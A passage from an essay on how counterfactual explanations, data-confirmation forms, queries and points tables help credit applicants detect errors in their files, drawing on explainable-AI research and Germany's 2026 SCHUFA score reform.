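One mistake can also put several wrong values in a file. Freiesleben and colleagues mention public records that belong to a different person with the same name. Suppose the lender has merged the applicant's file with her namesake's, which added the missed payment, two of the three credit applications and €5,000 of the debt. Her true score is 588. Wachter and colleagues treat errors in different inputs as independent, and on that assumption the truth about her looks very unlikely. It lies three units from the recorded inputs, one for each wrong input, while the closest counterfactual, which is false, lies only 0.55 away. The complete list names missed payments and credit applications and, as before, leaves out debt. If she reports only the missed payment, and the lender corrects only that, she gets her loan with 558 points, but the stranger's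 debt and applications stay in her file for the next lender.

Suppose that Aisha pays €750 a month on her debts out of a gross income of €2,500, which is 30%, and the bank's limit is 36%. The bank's software wrongly divides by her take-home pay of €1,875 and gets 40%. If the bank follows Huang and Grote's advice and asks her to confirm her debts and income, she will find both correct and miss the error, unless the bank also shows her the ratio. If the bank instead tells her that it would have approved her at a ratio of 36% or less, she can calculate that hers is 30% and see that something is wrong. A wrong formula is one of the three causes that Huang and Grote list, and here the counterfactual works better than a check of the underlying data.

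Aisha can calculate a ratio but not a credit score, so "a score of 620 would have been enough" gives her nothing to compare with her own life. Wachter and colleagues intend counterfactuals to go back beyond intermediate results like this score. They discuss MYCIN, an early medical program that identified bacteria from test results supplied by people, and remark that if an algorithm had also produced those results, a counterfactual search could have run through both steps to the original sample. For a credit score, the search would have to run from the bank's decision through the agency's formula to the payment history. The bank can't do this alone if the agency keeps its formula secret.

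Not every input has one true value. A self-employed person's income may vary so much that the recorded figure is neither right nor wrong, and she and the lender would have to agree on a period over which to measure it before the list could help.

Finally, the data may all be correct and the scoring rule wrong. Take an applicant who really has lived at her address for eight years and whose other inputs are as recorded before. She should have 554 points, but a programmer has typed a minus sign where the rule has a plus, so each year at the address subtracts 6 points and she gets 458. The proof does not apply because her recorded inputs are all true. The complete list of single-input counterfactuals has one entry, an income of €50,500. A list that included combinations would also show that she would have got the loan if she had only just moved in and had no missed payment. Most people would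 wonder why a shorter stay should help.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that when an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, as here, the model has an error somewhere near the person's data, but that this is no ground for overturning the decision about her. Counterfactuals are one of their test cases. If the system approves only one of two very similar applicants who ought to get the same answer, it is wrong about one of them, but its mistake may have been approving the other applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues add that most models have errors somewhere, so finding one is little evidence about the case at hand. By Huang and Grote's standard, the odd entry might still be enough to trigger a review, and a review would find the minus sign.

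### Advice for next time

Much of the software for computing counterfactuals is built for people seeking recourse, who accept the refusal. Somebody who contests a refusal thinks it was a mistake and wants the decision-maker to revoke or reconsider it. Huang and Grote observe that recourse also assumes a cooperative setting in which the person takes the decision to be sound, whereas people who contest a decision suspect an error that the decision-maker may not want them to find.

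Seeking recourse and contesting a decision call for different counterfactuals. A person who wants recourse needs a change that is as small and easy as possible, but the size of the change matters much less for contesting. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, for whom the smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience. He would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that he may rely on this second fact although it is not the smallest change. By the same reasoning, a counterfactual would matter for data errors when it is true of the person, even if it is far from the data in the file, as when a recorded salary is missing a zero.

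Recourse tools also leave out whatever a person can't change. Nobody can act on the advice to be three years younger, as Huang and Grote put it, so a sensible tool holds age fixed, and it holds past convictions fixed for the same reason. Suppose a parole system adds 2 points of risk for each previous conviction, 1 for each recent disciplinary report and 3 if the prisoner is under 25. It subtracts 1 for each course he has completed and recommends release at 10 points or fewer. A prisoner aged 24 has four convictions on file, two reports and one course, which makes 12 points. One of the convictions belongs to another man. Without it, the prisoner would have had 10 points and the system would have recommended release.

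The complete list of single-input counterfactuals has four entries: three convictions, no reports, three courses, or an age of 25 or more. A recourse tool drops the convictions and the age from the list and advises him to take two more courses or stay out of trouble. The advice is good, and if he follows it the system may well recommend his release next time, but the other man's conviction will still be in his file. The loan applicant would have the same problem. She can't go back and make a payment on time, so a careful recourse tool would hold missed payments fixed and not mention the false entry.

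Wachter and colleagues want the same explanations to help people contest a decision and learn how to get a better one. Huang and Grote doubt that a single counterfactual can do both, because the inputs that matter for contesting discrimination, such as race and age, are mostly ones that people can't change. The two purposes overlap more when the data are wrong, since finding an error in the recorded income helps both an applicant who wants to contest the decision and one who wants advice. But a lender that wants to serve both purposes would have to search for counterfactuals twice, once with the unchangeable inputs held fixed to give advice, and once with every input free to vary so that the applicant can check the data.

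## Who should choose which changes are tested?

A lender that wants to give useful advice may hold missed payments fixed in its search, and so never name a missed payment that was recorded in error. But a lender that knew about the error and wanted to hide it could run the same search and give the same reason. The letter would be true in both cases, and the applicant could not tell the two lenders apart.

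### Why the two sides want different explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish two settings. In a cooperative setting, everybody wants the most useful explanation, as when a company's engineers debug their own model. In an adversarial setting, the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. Their standard case is a customer who wants to contest a refused loan as discriminatory, where the bank can foresee that she will use its explanation against it.

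Inaccurate data cause a milder conflict than discrimination does. A lender loses business when it turns away a good borrower over a clerk's mistake, so at first both sides want the error found. Once the borrower disputes the refusal, the lender also has to consider the staff time a review takes and, if the error came from a merged file, the possibility that other customers have the same problem. Huang and Grote add that the institution may lose trust or face liability when an error comes out, which can give it a motive to hide one.

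Any short explanation leaves things out, so somebody has to choose what to include. Barocas and colleagues point out that explanations meant to return power to the applicant therefore also give the lender a new kind of power. A lender that sets interest rates by risk, for instance, must choose which rate the counterfactual should lead to. An applicant who learns what would have got her a loan at 14% still doesn't know what would have got her one at 6%.

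In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) coined the title term for the abuse of this choice, in which the decision-maker picks, from all the true counterfactuals, the ones that serve its own interests. The term recalls "p-hacking", in which a researcher runs many statistical analyses and publishes the one that worked. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to help the person understand why the system decided as it did. Huang and Grote reply that this is not enough for someone who contests a decision, because a fact can be grounds for a challenge, as race was for Kenji, without being the main reason for the result. The same is true of a false entry.

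### How far can a lender steer the explanation?

In an early experiment, reported in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) built the steering into the model itself. They trained neural networks for which the usual search found changes of about the same size for two groups, so an auditor comparing the groups would see no difference. The training also produced a small, fixed alteration to the inputs. If the model's owner added it to a favoured person's data before searching, the search found a much smaller change. In the paper's illustration, adding half a year to a man's age is enough.

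They tested this on German credit data and on data about violent crime in American communities, where the favoured group was communities without a black majority. With the 2017 search method, the alteration cut that group's average distance on the crime data from 35.3 to 1.8. The network was still 80.9% accurate, against 81.2% for an ordinary one. Across both datasets and four search methods, the alteration made the distances between 1.8 and 20.1 times shorter. The alteration works because the result these methods find for a neural network can depend on where the search starts. When the 2017 method started from a randomly shifted point on the crime data, the alteration made the distances only 1.2 times shorter, though accuracy dropped to 75.3%.

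Lenders can choose among the explanations that ordinary software finds. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data, which have 20 inputs. The lender's choice of model also affects which explanations are available. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals they generated for one model also worked for a second model that made the same decision about the person. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, were about equally accurate, but the linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single input and the random forest had none.

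The choice of software matters as much. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset with 14 inputs. One algorithm found no explanation. Of the others, one changed only the bank account input, another changed only the input for other investments, and a third changed all 14. Every input appeared in at least one explanation, but none appeared in all of them. A lender could therefore keep almost any input out of its letter to the applicant by switching algorithms. If the search has a random element, the lender could also rerun the same algorithm until it got an explanation it liked. Goethals and colleagues stress that the explanation sent would still be technically correct.

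Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best one available by the rule the provider actually uses. In their worked example, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job, and its software finds five counterfactuals. If the bank prefers the fewest changes, the best one raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. The bank does not want to send that explanation, so it announces a different rule, the shortest straight-line distance on scaled inputs. The best counterfactual is then an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31, at a distance of 1.025, against 1.044 for the one that changes her gender. Both rules are standard, but the bank chose between them after seeing which explanation each would give.

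They then simulated this on Adult, a public census dataset. For each person, a randomised search produced ten candidate explanations, and an imaginary provider suppressed those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the full code. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the shortest distance, the auditor could tell from the first ten people that some explanations were not the best available. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, all ten looked right. Among the first 100 people, the auditor would have found eight whose explanations broke the stated rule.

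The quality of the explanations didn't expose the provider either. Hinns and colleagues compared searches that could change any input with searches that could not change the sensitive ones, using the same 500 people and many random starting numbers. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the restricted searches changed fewer inputs on average. A lender that kept missed payments out of its search would probably be just as hard to detect, since its explanations might change fewer inputs than an honest lender's.

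All these experiments used public datasets and invented providers. They measure how much freedom a lender has to choose, but not how often lenders use it.

Hinns and colleagues recommend settling in advance how counterfactuals are chosen. Providers would declare the random starting numbers and the amount of computing they use in a search, and each sector, such as banking, would agree on standard rules for ranking counterfactuals. This would make the choice harder to manipulate, but applicants would still see only the counterfactuals that the rules selected. A complete list would remove the lender's choice, though the applicant would have to trust that it was complete.

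### Letting the person enter the values

Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that controllers could offer "auditing APIs", interfaces that let a person's or an outside auditor's software send requests to the controller's system. Users would request counterfactual explanations through these interfaces and perhaps compute them directly. The terms of service would have to permit such audits. Software would still search for the explanation, so a distance measure would still determine what the person sees.

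Huang and Grote let the person affected by the decision choose which changes to test. The person proposes a change and the system reports whether the result would have been different. They can do this several times, up to a limit. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a lawsuit over the use of personality tests to fill low-skill service jobs. Behm could ask whether he would have got an interview with a better test result, and then whether he would have got one if he had been of a different race. If he could not choose the changes, he might hear that a PhD would have got him the job, which could be true but useless to him.

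They designed these queries with suspicions like Behm's in mind. For a data error like the one behind Aisha's mortgage refusal, they would have the bank confirm her record with her, correct it and run the application again. A query reruns the application in the same way, but before the bank has accepted the correction. It lets her find out whether the error was decisive before she spends weeks gathering old statements.

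Queries suit data errors particularly well because somebody whose data are wrong knows the true value and only needs to enter it, whereas somebody who suspects discrimination has to guess which change mattered. The lender can't pick a convenient explanation by adjusting a distance measure or shifting a starting point, because the person chooses the change and the software does no searching.

Suppose the lender shows the loan applicant a form with the five recorded inputs. She sees a missed payment that isn't hers, changes the 1 to a 0 and leaves the rest. The tool returns 558 points and an approval. This one query shows the error was decisive, provided she is right about the payment and the other inputs are correct. The table shows the same test for the other errors from the previous section, all with a pass mark of 540.

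| What is wrong in the file | What she enters | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment belongs to somebody else | No missed payments | 558 | Approved |
| Address and debt | Four years at the address | 530 | Refused |
| Address and debt | Debt of €1,000 | 528 | Refused |
| Address and debt | Both corrections | 540 | Approved |
| File merged with a namesake's | No missed payments, one credit application, debt of €1,000 | 588 | Approved |
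| False missed payment, and a debt recorded too low | No missed payments, debt of €20,000 | 530 | Refused |

With the complete list, correcting the address and the debt took two rounds. Here one query with both corrections is enough, and one query would still be enough if more inputs were wrong. The applicant in the last row would be better off not mentioning her debt, because she would get the loan by correcting only the missed payment. A lender could reasonably ask her to confirm all the inputs before it relies on the result.

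She still has to notice the error first. One way around this is to give her a blank form. She fills in all five values from her own knowledge and papers, and the tool compares the decision they produce with the real one. If the two differ and her answers are right, errors in the recorded values changed the outcome, and comparing her answers with the file shows which values are wrong.

A blank form works for five inputs, or perhaps 40, but hardly for 5,000. Bordt and colleagues argue that once an outside examiner can query a system, its explanations become "useless", because the examiner can test the system directly. They have in mind examiners who run many cases, for example to look for discrimination. A single customer facing thousands of inputs could still use a list of counterfactuals to decide which ones to check. She could also check the list with a query. If the lender's list leaves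 out missed payments, and she is approved when she enters no missed payments, she has proved with one query that the list was incomplete.

If the input is a credit score, the person affected by the decision has no correct value to enter, so a query helps only if the tool also runs the credit agency's formula.

### What do the answers give away?

Each answer from the tool reveals something about the model. If the tool shows points, the lender's scorecard is easy to copy. The applicant's own file scores 518. Five more queries, each changing one input by one unit, reveal the weight of each input. Subtracting the weighted inputs from 518 then gives the constant, 468.

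A tool that shows only "approved" or "refused" reveals less per query, but someone can still use it to copy the scorecard. Starting with a range of €30,000 to €60,000 and testing the middle of the remaining range each time, they can find the income the applicant needs to within €100 in nine queries. They can then repeat the search with no missed payments, using nine more queries. If the threshold falls from €35,500 to €25,500, one missed payment raises the required income by €10,000. Doing the same for the other three inputs brings the total to 45 queries, after which they can predict every decision the scorecard makes.

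With a limit of three queries per person, 15 customers could do this together, so a personal limit does little to protect a simple scorecard. It protects a large neural network better, because copying one takes far more queries. A patient user may also be able to infer sensitive information about other customers from the answers, because the lender trained its model on their data. Huang and Grote note that technical safeguards exist but work only if the number of queries is limited. They accept a limit reluctantly, because each lost query lowers the person's chance of finding the evidence she needs. They suggest weighing privacy against usefulness according to what is at stake.

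Ordinary counterfactual explanations have these drawbacks too. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that they can reveal enough for the recipient to steal or game a proprietary model. A letter that names €35,500 tells the recipient in one sentence what would otherwise take nine queries to find.

How much a limit on queries hurts depends on what the person is looking for. Someone like Behm may have to test one suspicion after another, and Huang and Grote discuss whether he should start with the most plausible or spread his queries over different kinds of input. They compare him to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows the details of his own life but not which of them matter. A physician can ask that patient the right questions, and Huang and Grote propose that a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge do the same for people who contest decisions.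 Someone with wrong data can often test all the corrections in a single query. A case worker could help her more with the paperwork, such as finding out which documents the lender would accept. Somebody would still have to pay the case worker, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

People may also use what they learn to game the system. Huang and Grote expect this to favour the already privileged and so widen inequality in the long run. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals less likely to enable gaming than fuller disclosure, but a tool that answers any question discloses more than the few explanations they had in mind.

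Strategic responses are not always a problem. An applicant who responds by paying off debt has become a better borrower, at least by the lender's scorecard. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) assume that people who receive counterfactuals will focus their effort where it most improves their chances, and look for the combination of decision rules and explanations that works best when they do. Finding the best set of explanations is computationally hard even when the decision rule is fixed, but their algorithms did better than several simpler methods on lending and credit card data.

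In a dispute about data, an applicant could use the results of a query to make a false claim. If she learns that an income of €35,500 would have been enough, she may say that she earns that much. But the query doesn't change her record, and the lender can ask for a payslip before changing it. The risk is greater for facts that are hard to document, such as how long someone has lived with a relative.

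### How could anyone know that the tool runs the real model?

In practice, according to Bordt and colleagues, an examiner makes a query by specifying a hypothetical person, and the provider computes the answer privately and passes it on. The answer doesn't show which model produced it, so a lender might use a simplified copy, a newer version or, if it is dishonest, a program that refuses everybody. Outsiders can sometimes see a mismatch, as in a Vienna case, discussed below, in which the information given contradicted the result.

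The applicant can begin by entering her data exactly as recorded. The tool should return 518 points and a refusal. If it doesn't, something is wrong, but a matching result proves little. The tool might only repeat the decision on file, or it might calculate the result properly but with a newer model. If the lender has since raised the pass mark from 540 to 550, for example, her recorded data would still lead to a refusal. So would her corrected address and debt, although they would have been enough for approval under the original pass mark.

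Several customers can check the tool better than one can. If they pool their letters, they can enter each person's recorded inputs and see whether the tool reproduces all the real decisions. The most useful cases are people who were only just approved, because a tool with a stricter rule than the one actually used would refuse them.

The tool's answers can also contradict the lender's description of its model. Hinns and colleagues show that a set of explanations may imply a pattern too complex for the kind of model the provider claims to use. Suppose the lender says it uses a plain scorecard, which adds up points for each input. The tool refuses the applicant on her recorded data, approves her with an income of €36,000, and approves her with no missed payments. If it then refuses her with both changes, it cannot be using a plain scorecard. Under any such scorecard, the two approved versions'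 scores would add up to the same total as the two refused versions' scores, which is impossible when both approved scores are at least 540 and both refused scores are below 540. A large neural network could produce this pattern, so the check works only where the lender has committed to a simple model.

Only someone with access to the lender's systems can be certain that the public tool matches the model behind the decisions. If the lender has archived that model, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, an auditor could rerun a sample of past decisions to confirm that the results match, then run customers' queries through the archived copy and compare the answers with the public tool's. The lender could also publish a digital fingerprint of each model on the day it enters service, so that nobody could later swap the archived file undetected.

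Auditing is much easier when the applicant enters the values herself than when the lender provides the explanation. Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor who can reproduce an explanation exactly cannot know what else the provider computed and discarded. The auditor doesn't need to know this if the applicant enters the values. Someone still has to pay for the archive, the tool and the auditor. Wachter and colleagues called the question of who should pay an important political issue and left it unresolved.

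## Do people find errors better in an explanation or in the whole record?

An applicant who can enter her own values into the lender's system doesn't depend on the lender's choice of counterfactuals, but she still has to notice that a recorded value is wrong. Huang and Grote would handle that step without explanations. In their mortgage example, the bank would ask Aisha to confirm its record of her and would run the application again after any correction.

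Showing people the whole record is attractive partly because it requires little. The bank doesn't have to search for counterfactuals or choose a measure of distance, so it can't use those choices to influence what Aisha sees, and she learns nothing about the model that she could pass on to others. People can also find errors in the record that an explanation omits. The loan applicant whose file was merged with her namesake's could correct all three errors at once on a confirmation form, including the debt that the complete list of counterfactuals left out.

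The proposal also moves some of the work of finding errors to the bank, which would start the check by asking every applicant to confirm her data. Huang and Grote observe that a person who contests a decision has to detect the error herself, whereas developers and decision-makers have to show that the model is reliable overall. If the bank asked before deciding, it would also reach people who never complain, such as a borrower who gets her loan but pays a higher rate because of a false entry.

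Huang and Grote argue for the proposal but do not test it on people. For it to work, a person has to see the false entry and recognise that it is false.

### How far one reading gets

Suppose an applicant is willing to spend an hour checking her record, which contains one false entry. Suppose also that the entry is equally likely to be anywhere in the record and that she recognises it if she gets to it. Her chance of finding it is the share of the record she can read in the hour.

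| Items in the record | At 10 seconds each | At 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 250 | 100% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 0.6% |

Asking people to check the whole record is hard to improve on when the record is a short application form. It fails for a long record unless the bank asks only about the inputs the system used, and even that isn't enough if there were thousands of them.

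People also make mistakes when they check. If the applicant recognises a false entry 90% of the time, she will find both the wrong address and the wrong debt, which matter only together, about 81% of the time. If she also wrongly disputes one correct entry in fifty, she will raise about one false alarm on a 40-item form and about 200 on a record of 10,000 items. The bank would have to investigate all her disputes to find the valid one.

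Finding errors also depends on what the borrower knows. She knows her salary, her date of birth and the year she moved in better than anyone, but she may not know how many companies checked her credit in the past twelve months, because the companies made those enquiries. Inferred data are even harder to check, since nobody can confirm that their risk of falling behind on repayments is 7%. A form that lists the data the bank holds also won't show what is missing, so if an old loan she repaid on time never reached the file, she has to think of it herself.

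### People who did check their files

The US Federal Trade Commission came close to testing the proposal in a study it reported to Congress in December 2012. With help, 1,001 consumers checked their own reports from the three big American credit agencies, and 26% identified at least one error that could matter to a lender. After they disputed the entries, the agencies changed the reports of 21% of all participants. As a result, about 13% of participants got a different credit score, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, in which credit usually costs less.

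People who are guided through their records find many errors, but most of the errors make little difference. Among people who found one, about half had their score change and about a fifth moved to a better category. A person who only reads her record can't tell whether an error affects her score or category. She would learn this from Huang and Grote's second step, running the application again.

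The study counted only errors that participants noticed, so it can't show how many they missed. It probably also undercounted errors in their favour, which borrowers have little reason to dispute. And American credit reports are fairly easy to check, since they consist largely of accounts, balances and payments that people can compare with their own records.

Later figures are higher but less reliable. In 2021 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports asked volunteers to check their credit reports, and 34% of nearly 6,000 found at least one error. Most of the errors were in personal details such as names and addresses, and only 11% of the volunteers found one in their account information. When Consumer Reports repeated the exercise in 2024 with the non-profit WorkMoney, 44% found an error, and more than a quarter found one that could hurt their credit. People who already suspect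 a mistake are more likely to volunteer, so these figures don't show how common errors are in the population.

### A table of inputs and points

A lender could also disclose each input together with what it contributed to the result. For the loan applicant, whose missed payment belongs to a stranger, the table would look like this:

| Input | Recorded | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 468 |
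| Income | €30,000 | +120 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −40 |
| Years at the address | 2 | +12 |
| Recent credit applications | 3 | −30 |
| Debt | €6,000 | −12 |
| Total | | 518 |
| Needed for approval | | 540 |

She can check the recorded values as she would on a confirmation form. She can then use the points to judge how much an error mattered, without asking the lender to run anything. She is 22 points short and the missed payment lowered her score by 40, so that error decided the outcome. If the address and the debt had been wrong instead, she could have worked out that correcting them would add 12 and 10 points, exactly the 22 she needed.

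For a scorecard, she can work out every counterfactual from such a table by changing any combination of rows and adding up the result. A table for 20 inputs has only 20 rows, however many combinations there are. The next table compares the forms for the errors discussed so far, assuming that she recognises every false value she is shown.

| What is wrong | Closest counterfactual | Complete single-input list | Confirming the inputs | Table of points |
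|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of €36,000 recorded as €30,000 | Names it | Names it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Stranger's missed payment | Misses it | Names it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Address and debt | Misses both | Names the address | Finds both | Finds both |
| File merged with a namesake's | Misses all three | Leaves out the debt | Finds all three | Finds all three |
| Minus sign in the scoring rule | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Shows −48 for eight years at the address |

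The confirmation form and the table work equally well for the first four rows, but with the form she has to wait for the rerun to learn whether an error was decisive. Only the table helps with the last row, because the data there are all correct.

An applicant can work out how correcting an error would change her score only if the lender discloses the points for values other than her own. If the scorecard groups values into bands, an applicant who sees only "5.43 points" next to a wrong value can't tell what the right one would have earned. The lender has to publish the whole schedule of points, and with it the scorecard. That is a real drawback for a lender that keeps its formula secret, though a tool that answers queries would also reveal a simple scorecard.

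The larger limitation is that many models have no such table of points. In a neural network, the effect of a higher income may depend on payment history, address and many other inputs, so it can't be given a fixed number of points. The lender can still list the inputs and their values and, if there are thousands, add counterfactuals to give the person somewhere to start.

### Germany's twelve criteria

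On 17 March 2026 Germany's best-known credit agency, SCHUFA, adopted the table. SCHUFA is a private company, owned mostly by German banks, that holds data on about 68 million people. Banks, phone companies and online shops consult it before they sign a contract, and people looking for a flat often need a SCHUFA report too (Schaaf 2026, *Schufa*). Until 2026 SCHUFA treated the calculation of its score as a trade secret. Since 20 November 2026 German law has also required it to disclose what most influences the score.

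The new score runs from 100 to 999. According to SCHUFA, people can work it out themselves by adding up their points on twelve criteria. Expatica's *Credit score in Germany*, a guide for foreigners, lists most of them: payment defaults, the age of the oldest bank account and credit card, time at the current address, recent enquiries and instalment loans, and current loans with their remaining terms. The law firm PwC Legal says the twelve replace about 250 data points, whereas Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, says around 100 criteria. They may be counting different things. A Handelsblatt report, reposted by the trade association BIIA, describes the twelve as a selection from 250 possible criteria, and an old score need not have used all of them.

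At a minute each, 250 items take more than four hours to check and twelve take twelve minutes. SCHUFA made its score explainable by dropping most of the inputs, so the time saved comes from a simpler model rather than a better explanation of the old one.

The points can show a lot about a single error. PwC Legal reports the points for payment disruptions, which carry more weight than any other negative factor. The last column shows how many points somebody who has always paid loses because of a false entry, if the other eleven criteria stay the same.

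| What the file contains | Points | Cost of the entry if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| No payment disruption | 264 | |
| One disruption, just settled | 100 | 164 |
| One disruption, settled a year ago | 135 | 129 |
| One disruption, settled two years ago | 152 | 112 |
| An unsettled disruption | no score | no score |

A woman who has never missed a bill and sees 135 points in this row knows that the file is wrong, and roughly what the false entry looks like. If the false entry is still open, SCHUFA calculates no score, so she has no points to compare, but she can ask why the score is missing. Such errors could affect many people. In the first half of 2025, companies reported 325,000 people to SCHUFA as bad payers for the first time, according to the Handelsblatt report. If one report in a hundred concerned the wrong person, 3,250 people would have gained a false entry in those six months.

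Other criteria are harder to check because each condenses several items in the record. A person who thinks her number of recent enquiries is too high needs the list of enquiries to see which ones aren't hers. The age of her oldest bank account depends on SCHUFA having the right accounts. For these criteria, the table doesn't replace the record, but she can use a suspicious row to find the few entries behind it, which the right of access under Article 15 covers.

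### Is it the score that decided?

Before the reform, Germans could ask for a "basic score", but companies saw a different one, according to the Handelsblatt report. Under the new system, both are meant to see the same score. Only around 25% of the companies that used the old industry scores have switched, including eight of SCHUFA's 100 largest score customers, according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*. SCHUFA expected about half of its customers to use the new score by the end of 2026. The transition runs until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval.

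SCHUFA also sells other assessments. Hesse summarises research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which found that SCHUFA has offered a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, queried about 300 times a week, and that some large customers can get data from a pool of 40 additional criteria. The consumer federation vzbv and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch object that people can't retrace these in the same way. SCHUFA replies that it never promised to offer only one score. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) also reported that companies can get extra credit data on request and that SCHUFA rejects the criticism.

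The new table can expose an error even if the bank used the old score. SCHUFA calculates both scores from its stored data, so a stranger's unpaid bill recorded there by mistake will probably lower both. But if the bank used the old score, the table can't show that the error was decisive, because its points belong to a different formula.

Even when the bank does use the new score, the table lacks the pass mark. A counterfactual from the bank would supply it. Suppose the bank tells an applicant with 560 points that 620 would have been enough. The table gives her 135 points in a row that wrongly records a payment disruption. Without that false entry she would have 129 more points, so her true score is 689. If the rest of the bank's check was in order, the error was decisive, and she needs both the bank's statement and the SCHUFA row to show it.

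The rest of the check matters too, because the bank has other data. SCHUFA says that banks use its score alongside various other information. Income, for example, doesn't count towards the score, but most lenders will want to know it.

### What people still could not work out

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published in June by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, evaluates early reactions to the score, using cases that people brought to its members' advice centres between March and May. It warns that these cases were especially striking and can't be used to infer how often such problems occur, either among people who seek advice or in the population.

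Several people reported that their score had dropped when the system changed, although their finances had not. Some fell from the top grades to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient". They could not work out why, and when they asked SCHUFA, some got only a general account of the procedure. One man asked for a review and was told that his score was correct and could not be changed.

These people wanted to know why their scores had dropped when the rules changed, but a table of points contains only the result under the new rules. To explain the drop, SCHUFA would have had to disclose the old calculation as well. Some of them knew that the old and new values weren't comparable but still didn't understand the drop.

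Others understood the points well enough to object to them. A man in Bavaria complained that he lost points for switching providers to save money. A 22-year-old objected to criteria that count a short history against him. Somebody in Hesse asked what his flat had to do with his finances. They were objecting to the rule, not the data, and probably could not have done so as precisely under the old secret score. Even if the table didn't make anybody happier, that counts in its favour.

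A man from Lower Saxony had more than €300,000 at his disposal, no debts and a score of 695. The score ignores savings, but the published points at least show where to look for an error. If his payment record is clean, it earns him 264 points, and the other eleven criteria have brought him 431 of a possible 735. Either those criteria reflect facts such as a recent move or a new bank account, or the data for one of them is wrong.

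Only one of the quoted complaints is plainly about wrong data. A man disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address, and SCHUFA wanted a certificate of residence that he would have to pay for. He also asked where the entry came from and got no answer. vzbv doesn't explain how he noticed the error, so it is unclear whether the points led him to it.

The federation also asks how people can find out what effect the score had on whether they got a loan or a phone contract, which is the same problem as the missing pass mark.

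### Who looks at all?

Each of these forms helps only people who read it. Fiedler (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, reports a survey by the comparison website Verivox, published the day after the new score started, in which most respondents had never looked up their score. Until then, the free way to do so had been to send a request by post. Since December 2025 people have also been able to see their data in a new online account, and Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, mentions an app as well, so more people may now have looked up their score.

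Subscriptions give a firmer but narrower figure. SCHUFA and its subsidiary Forteil had 700,000 subscription customers at the end of 2025, 83,000 more than a year earlier, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*. That is about 1% of the people in SCHUFA's files. The figure excludes people who use the free services, so it is a minimum for the number who monitor their data.

More people presumably check their files after a bank refuses them than out of curiosity. Someone who hasn't been refused has little reason to check, and here Huang and Grote's proposal has an advantage over the table, because the bank asks her the question and she doesn't need to have thought of it herself.

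The survey also suggests that many people may not know what to check in the whole record. Only about one in ten respondents mostly understood how SCHUFA judges creditworthiness, and the average respondent got more than half of the statements wrong. Many wrongly believed that a high income or savings raise the score. Few knew that a current mortgage can raise it, because it implies that the borrower has already passed a credit check. Someone with these beliefs may look for her salary in the record, suspect an omission when she doesn't find it, and ignore the opening date of her credit card. A list of the inputs would correct her beliefs, and a table of points would do so more precisely. A single counterfactual would correct her only about the input it named.

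### What experiments have tested

Counterfactual statements are easy to understand. Huang and Grote cite psychological research which suggests that, at some point between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about what might have happened. Counterfactual explanations are also easier to understand than summary statistics about a model, but they may not help people notice mistakes.

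The best-known warning is more about the table of data than about the counterfactual. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result. Some models used two inputs and others eight. The models otherwise behaved identically, so any difference had to come from the presentation.

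People who saw the workings of a model with two inputs were better at predicting its answers, but they did not follow its advice more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as one about an unusual flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, probably because they had too much information to deal with.

This doesn't apply directly to a refused borrower. The participants judged other people's flats, knowing only what the screen showed, whereas a borrower knows whether she missed a payment. The mistake they had to notice was also in the model's answer, not its inputs. The nearest case in the loan example is the minus sign in the scoring rule. The table shows −48 next to eight years at the same address, which I counted as an advantage of the table, but the experiment gives some reason to think that many people would miss the minus sign. For ordinary data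 errors, it suggests more modestly that a lender might ask people to confirm the recorded values before showing them the points.

Research on counterfactuals has mostly studied which ones people prefer. In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 crowd workers chose between counterfactuals and preferred the closest one in 63.81% of cases. A second study took 41 people through realistic credit applications over two days. The researchers used it to build a two-stage model of how people choose, which predicted the preferred counterfactual with 84.37% accuracy.

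The study concerns recourse, so people were weighing effort rather than looking for false entries. Still, the first result weakens the case for sending only the closest counterfactual, since even people who accept the data would often have picked a different one.

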